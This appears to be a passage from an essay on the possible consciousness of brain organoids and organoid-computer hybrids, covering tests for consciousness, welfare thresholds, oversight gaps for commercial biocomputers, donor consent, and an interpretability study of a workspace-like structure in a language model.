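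This procedure does not suit a hybrid in which software supplies the workspace, because functionalists would want to test the whole device. Researchers therefore have to decide what they are testing before they choose a test.

Electrodes could also force neurons to produce a marker of consciousness. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, discuss a thought experiment in which scientists record every spike in someone's brain during an experience, then make the same neurons fire in the same order. The artificial signals determine when each neuron fires, so the neurons no longer influence one another, and it is unclear whether the experience would return. Neurobiologists already trigger spikes like this in single neurons and small networks, so someone could make a culture reproduce a fragment of "conscious" activity. Under IIT, the copied activity would not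 count towards consciousness, because the theory is about how neurons affect one another. A test should therefore stimulate the tissue briefly and measure the activity it then produces on its own.

Anaesthetics provide another check. If a supposed marker of consciousness survived a dose of propofol that would make a person unconscious, the culture would probably be producing it differently from how people do. If the marker disappeared and then returned when researchers washed out the drug, that would show only that it depended on working neurons. Anaesthetics affect many living things; ether, for example, stops a Venus flytrap from closing.

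Comparing several drugs would be more informative. In people, propofol and xenon reduce the complexity index, while ketamine leaves it high at doses that make patients unresponsive but able to dream. Researchers could check whether an organoid shows the same pattern at concentrations matched to those in a patient's brain. A general loss of activity would not explain a match, and software with no information about the drugs would be unlikely to produce one. The organoid might still match only because the drugs act on the same receptors in a dish as in a brain, so researchers would also need to test cortical slices and cerebellar organoids.

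## What would follow if such a system were a serious candidate?

If a hybrid met most of the theories' conditions, its makers would have to decide how to treat it before anyone knew whether it was conscious. Some people would also take it as evidence about AI, because part of it would be a computer.

### Feeling good or bad

Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, matters more for welfare than consciousness in general. A hybrid whose only experience was a patch of blue that appeared when a certain electrode fired would feel no worse if its operators changed the task, raised the current or switched it off. If the experience hurt, the same choices would matter a great deal. Alta Charo made a similar distinction when she told KIOS that tissue carrying pain signals does not suffer if it has no pathway for emotional aversion.

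Some theories of consciousness are more useful than others for judging whether an experience is unpleasant. IIT gives little help, and a workspace could broadcast only neutral information. Seth and the brainstem theorists connect feeling with the control of bodily needs, so on their views the changes that would make a hybrid a stronger candidate would also make it riskier to build. Unlike a culture that responds to Braille letters, one that controlled its own oxygen supply would have a need that could go unmet, and if it felt anything, running short of oxygen might feel bad.

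In *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, Kreitmair is not convinced that good and bad feelings deserve special weight. She asks whether, in a system with no sense of time, an unpleasant state unconnected to anything before or after it matters more than an equally isolated experience of blue. But a moment of pain seems bad while it lasts, even if the sufferer neither expects nor remembers it. Patients would object to a surgeon who replaced their anaesthetic with a drug that only erased their memory of the operation. The comparison isn't exact, because the patient would feel the pain continue from one moment to the next. Kreitmair's point may justify giving very brief pain less weight, but not treating it like an experience of blue.

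### A threshold for precaution

The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a way to act without first settling which theory is right. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. Birch thinks the precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and he wants panels of ordinary citizens to help decide what is proportionate.

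He proposes that an organoid would become a sentience candidate if it developed or was connected to a working brainstem, meaning one that regulated arousal and produced cycles of sleep and waking. An artificial brainstem would count too. This threshold should appeal to more than the brainstem theorists, because many people who think consciousness arises in the cortex agree that the brainstem keeps the cortex awake. Brainstem tissue alone, such as the organoids in Kathuria's laboratory, would not be enough, because it has nothing whose arousal it could regulate.

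A hybrid could reach Birch's threshold more easily than an organoid, because engineers might be able to build a device that switches the tissue between active and sleep-like states instead of growing a brainstem. It is unclear how much the device would have to do. A timer that changed the stimulation every twelve hours would produce a cycle, but few people would call it equivalent to a brainstem. A regulator who adopted the threshold for hybrids would need to specify which functions count, such as responding to the condition of the tissue.

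Hybrids may be less likely to meet Birch's other condition, that the evidence be good enough to design precautions. Nobody knows whether a culture that could feel would find DishBrain's random pulses worse than orderly ones. The pulses look like a punishment because they followed a miss, but the researchers chose them for being unpredictable. Without some idea of what is bad for a system, its makers can do little except limit how many they build.

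### Should protection rise with the level of consciousness?

In 2019 Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed graded protections for brain organoids. Under their proposal, the usual rules for research on human cells are enough for organoids that clearly lack consciousness. If an organoid is or could plausibly be conscious, researchers should minimise its possible suffering and use as few organoids as they can. Organoids with more advanced mental abilities would need even stricter protection.

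Researchers disagree about how to rank even the tissue they have now. Hoppe, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain organoid code of conduct*, suggest a continuum of moral significance based on tissue complexity. They put organoids containing a loose mixture of cells from several brain regions near the bottom, better organised organoids of one region above them, and connected organoids higher still. Wood and colleagues, however, consider unguided organoids, which contain such mixtures, among the most likely to become conscious.

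Kreitmair objects to ranking organoids by how conscious they are, because she thinks consciousness has no levels. In her view, either there is something it is like to be a system or there isn't. A sighted person may be conscious of more than a blind person but is not more conscious. She therefore rejects using the perturbational complexity index to measure an organoid's level of consciousness, and using that level to determine its moral status and so how much protection it deserves.

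In her view, the moral status that comes from consciousness depends on how varied and complex a system's experiences can be. She compares a creature that can experience only light or darkness with one that can have a thousand different experiences, and argues that the death of the second would be a greater loss. But researchers cannot learn what an organoid experiences from a single number such as the complexity index, and knowing that a workspace was active would not give them enough detail either. She concludes that researchers are unlikely to be able to work out what protection an organoid needs from measurements of consciousness. They will probably have to make a value judgement about how much risk of misjudging its moral status they can accept.

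Supporters of IIT would reject Kreitmair's premise because they treat Φ as the quantity of consciousness. But she is right that a score on the complexity index cannot show how much a system matters, since a higher score could go with a richer neutral experience or with a more painful one.

Her argument is less of a problem for Koplin and Savulescu, who can drop the idea of levels and still ask for protection whenever consciousness is plausible. It also fits Birch's approach, because his threshold is one way of making the value judgement she thinks researchers need, and it does not require knowing exactly what an organoid feels.

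### Is the concern premature?

Thomas Hartung, a founder of the organoid intelligence programme, told JMIR that the experiments are still very far from producing anything relevant to ethicists, although an ethicist attends all of his laboratory's meetings. Guo-li Ming, an organoid researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, also thinks it is too soon to worry about consciousness. Hoppe and colleagues report that in 2021 a panel of the US National Academies judged it "extremely unlikely" that organoids would be capable of awareness or pain in the foreseeable future.

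Unnecessary restrictions could harm patients. According to the 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), advocates for families living with Rett syndrome, severe autism and Alzheimer's disease attended the meeting in California and did not want the research to slow down. According to the Dana Foundation's shorter account of the meeting, published under the same title (2026), ethicists there accepted that rigid bans based on speculation could stop valuable work.

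The sceptics are probably right about present tissue, but people could still start writing rules too late. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist who worked on organoid guidelines about five years ago, told KIOS that his group had taken a "wait and see attitude" and that the technology had since advanced "rather quickly". The 2025 Asilomar Conference report notes that some organoids now have one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, and that scientists increasingly regard bees as potentially sentient. The comparison is a reason not to dismiss organoids for being small, but a bee is still a better candidate because it has senses, moves around and looks for food.

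The argument about patients also gives little support to biocomputing. A scientist who studies a human brain disease may have no good substitute for human neurons, but an engineer who wants to classify patterns of touch can use a chip. In the Braille experiment, the software did about as well on clean data without the organoids. If the tissue could suffer, and the usual standards for animal research applied, the engineer would have to explain why something that cannot suffer would not work. Sceptics at Asilomar asked whether biocomputing meets a compelling need or is a technology in search of applications.

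### What the present rules cover

Most existing oversight protects cell donors and laboratory animals, not the tissue itself. In the United States, one kind of committee reviews research on people, including donor consent, and another reviews research on animals. Some institutions have a third for stem-cell research. The 2025 Asilomar Conference report points out that these committees review submitted projects one at a time and do not monitor what many laboratories together are making possible.

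Animals that receive human organoids raise a more immediate welfare problem than organoids in a dish, because few people doubt that a rat can feel pain. The committees that protect research animals usually assume that an animal has the normal abilities of its species. A transplant might change those abilities, so some participants at Asilomar wanted broader review of certain experiments.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research issues the main professional guidelines. The 2021 version sorts research into categories, from work that scientists only have to report, through work that needs specialised review, to work they should not do. The society has substantially revised the guidelines only three times in eighteen years. Several people at Asilomar also doubted that it had the expertise to judge sentience.

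In Britain, the Human Tissue Act 2004 does not cover organoids, because it excludes anything made from human cells outside the body. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) concludes that new legislation would be premature, because organoids lack the complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience. It recommends guidance instead, along with regular review of whether the law needs to change. In October 2026 the council announced an alliance of regulators, funders and tissue banks to write that guidance. According to the announcement, *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, the alliance will consider organoids combined with computers and try to agree on what sentience means for such tissue.

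No international body monitors the field yet. In November 2025 Sergiu Pașca, Hank Greely and fifteen others called in *Science* for a "continuing international process to watch, and to guide, the progress of this field". Pașca and Greely then brought seventy people to Asilomar, where scientists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. The participants agreed that a new system should follow developments in the field, write practical guidance and help local committees with difficult cases, but they did not decide who should run it. They also discussed triggers for mandatory review, based on some combination of an organoid's size, complexity and function. Worldview Studio, the firm that designed the meeting, has proposed spending two to three years on a first set of guidelines and a way to monitor the field.

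### Do the rules reach commercial biocomputers?

Cortical Labs can sell a CL1 without running a clinical trial, using animals or publishing a paper, so it can avoid many of the reviews that research on human tissue normally goes through.

| Source of oversight | What it covers | Would it reach a company that sells or rents living computers? |
|---|---|---|
| US committees for research on people | Donors and their consent | Perhaps not, if the company buys an existing cell line |
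| US animal-care committees | Laboratory animals | Only if the company uses animals |
| Stem-cell society's guidelines | Stem-cell research, by level of review | Only if the company, or an organisation it depends on, adopts them |
| UK Human Tissue Act | Human tissue, but not what people make from its cells outside the body | No |
| Funders and journals | Work they pay for or publish | Only if the company wants a grant or a publication |
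| Tissue banks | Use of the cells they supply | Yes, if the company gets its cells from one |

Cortical Labs and FinalSpark both work with bioethicists, according to JMIR. That is better than nothing, but no one requires it, so a competitor could choose not to. It also leaves open who is responsible for what customers do. A buyer could connect a culture to a body, or train it with a new kind of feedback, without the manufacturer knowing.

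The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids Report Recommendations* names commercial institutions among those that should keep records of their organoid projects. The council also wants British tissue banks to refuse requests from abroad when the planned use would not meet British legal or ethical standards. Setting conditions on tissue supply may currently be the most practical way to influence companies, because they all need human cells. But a bank's conditions would not affect a company that recruited its own donors.

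### Donors who do not know about the computers

A comment in *Nature* in July 2026 argued that consent is a more immediate problem than consciousness. Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026) reports its warning that someone who gives tissue for cancer research may not imagine that cells derived from it could become part of a computer. Many biobanks rely on broad consent, in which a donor agrees to research that nobody has planned yet. The forms usually describe health research and rarely mention computing or engineering.

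The paper compares this with the case of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe. In the 1990s some members gave blood for diabetes research. They later discovered that researchers had also used the samples to study ancestry and mental illness, and the dispute went to court.

Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* gives the authors' proposals in order of preference:

1. Researchers create new cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing.
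2. If that isn't possible, they ask earlier donors for permission again.
3. If neither is feasible, an independent ethics committee decides whether they can use the existing cells.

The authors accept that researchers may be unable to identify or contact the donors of older samples. If laboratories mainly used old lines, the third option could become the norm. But the first option should be realistic for most new projects. Stem cells can keep dividing in the laboratory, so a company would need only a few willing donors to supply many machines.

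Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference did not agree on how specific consent should be. A form that lists every possible use would burden donors and restrict useful research, while a vague one might leave out a use they would object to. Some donors may dislike the idea of a human-machine hybrid. Others may worry that an organoid could keep their memories, which is scientifically implausible but could still affect their decision. Greely told Undark that controversial areas need "something more than just a blanket consent". Biocomputing seems a clear example, because its purpose differs from the medical research donors usually have in mind.

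Better consent would protect the donor but not the organoid. If a hybrid could suffer, a donor's permission would not justify hurting it.

### A workspace without living tissue

Large language models have no living cells, but they perform some of the functions that present hybrids lack. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the J-space, the workspace-like part of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

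They looked for information inside the model that it was ready to put into words, whether or not it did. To find it, they measured the average influence of each pattern of internal activity on the model's possible output across many contexts. The patterns they found, which make up the J-space, accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in activity in each layer.

In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced the J-space's representation of "Spanish" with "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. It also gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The J-space therefore affected the model's deliberate answers without controlling its automatic next-word prediction. When the researchers removed most of the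 J-space's content, the model became worse at flexible reasoning but kept most of its basic abilities.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark because it gives researchers a version of workspace theory whose mechanism they can test. They are most interested in the fact that the workspace emerged during training, without anyone designing it. In their view, information needs only to be globally available in this way to be conscious. They accept that Claude has many of the features a functionalist would take as signs of some degree of consciousness.

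They also list important differences from a brain. Claude has no body, no lasting memory, and no brainstem mechanisms for staying awake. Its activity does not continue by itself as a brain's does, although each word it writes becomes part of its next input. The evidence for ignition is incomplete. When the model received ambiguous information, the J-space quickly settled on one interpretation, but it isn't clear that its capacity is limited in the same way as a person's.

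These results give someone who already accepts workspace theory a reason to take the possibility of machine consciousness more seriously. They do not rebut Seth or supporters of IIT, who never denied that software could copy the functions of a workspace.

### Would a conscious hybrid show that silicon can be conscious?

Even if we knew that a hybrid was conscious, its neurons might be responsible for all of its experience, with the chip only supplying signals, as an eye does. Electrodes in a blind patient's visual cortex have produced simple visual experiences, and nobody concluded from this that the electrodes were conscious.

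Evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more likely when the first theory is true. Biological naturalists, functionalists and supporters of IIT all allow that living neurons with the right organisation could be conscious, so a conscious hybrid would not settle their disagreement about silicon.

In a hybrid with a software workspace, changing what the software broadcast would not establish whether the software was part of the conscious system. Even if the experience changed too, the tissue would have received different signals, so its own activity could explain the change. Researchers would have to replace the tissue's functions with silicon and show that the experience continued, but they would then face the usual problem of how to tell whether it had.

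A conscious hybrid would still be informative about other arguments over AI:

- **Bodies.** If an isolated organoid was conscious, AI's lack of a body would not be enough to rule out consciousness. If hybrids became conscious only when they controlled a robot or a simulated body, a natural body would be unnecessary, but some kind of body might still matter.
- **Behaviour.** A hybrid could be conscious and still be poor at Pong. That would make it harder to infer a lack of consciousness from limited abilities. It would not show that an impressive system, such as a language model that writes fluently, was conscious.
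- **Scale.** If a few million neurons were enough, consciousness would not require anything near the size of a human brain. This would not reveal how large an AI system needs to be, because there is no agreed way to convert neurons into the numerical settings of a language model.

### The same task in tissue and software

Researchers could clarify the disagreement between the theories by giving tissue and software the same task. They could use trace conditioning, which Dehaene and Naccache recommend as a test for Claude. If a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, people can learn to blink at the tone without being aware of the connection. In trace conditioning, a gap of one or two seconds separates the tone from the puff, and learning seems to require awareness because the person has to keep the tone in mind.

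Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested a version with words. The first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing J-space content made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

Researchers could send a pulse to a culture through one electrode and, after a gap, send another through a second electrode. If the culture learned to link the two, its activity should change just before the second pulse was due. Present organoids may not hold a signal long enough, but suppose a future one succeeded and a program on an ordinary chip did equally well.

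| Theory | Verdict on the tissue | Verdict on the program |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | A better candidate, if the held signal reaches many processes | A better candidate, on the same condition |
| Recurrent processing | Depends on feedback between sensory stages, not on success | Possible only if the function of feedback is what counts |
| Biological naturalism | Possible, especially if the tissue also regulates a body | Not conscious |
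| IIT | Possible, depending on its physical connections | At most many tiny complexes, none of them matching the program |

The two systems would perform the task equally well but differ in material and physical structure, so the theories would imply different verdicts about them. The task would not show which verdict was correct, and no theory would lose support, because every theory in the table is compatible with both systems succeeding. The unfolding argument raises the same difficulty for comparisons between networks with and without feedback.

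Matched tasks could test the narrower claim, held by Klatzmann and Doerig's Type B naturalists, that living tissue matters because it processes information in ways that machines cannot. The claim would gain support if tissue kept performing some function linked to consciousness that engineers could not reproduce in software, and would lose most of its appeal if they reproduced every such function. Neither result would sway Type A naturalists or supporters of IIT, since they do not expect consciousness to affect performance.

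Anyone unsure which theory is right therefore has some reason to consider precautions for both hybrids and language models. Precautions for a hybrid could begin with its physical needs, such as oxygen, but it is harder to know where to begin with a language model. Dehaene and Naccache mention research in which Claude's emotions varied in intensity, but a model might represent distress only because this helps it write about distress, without feeling any.
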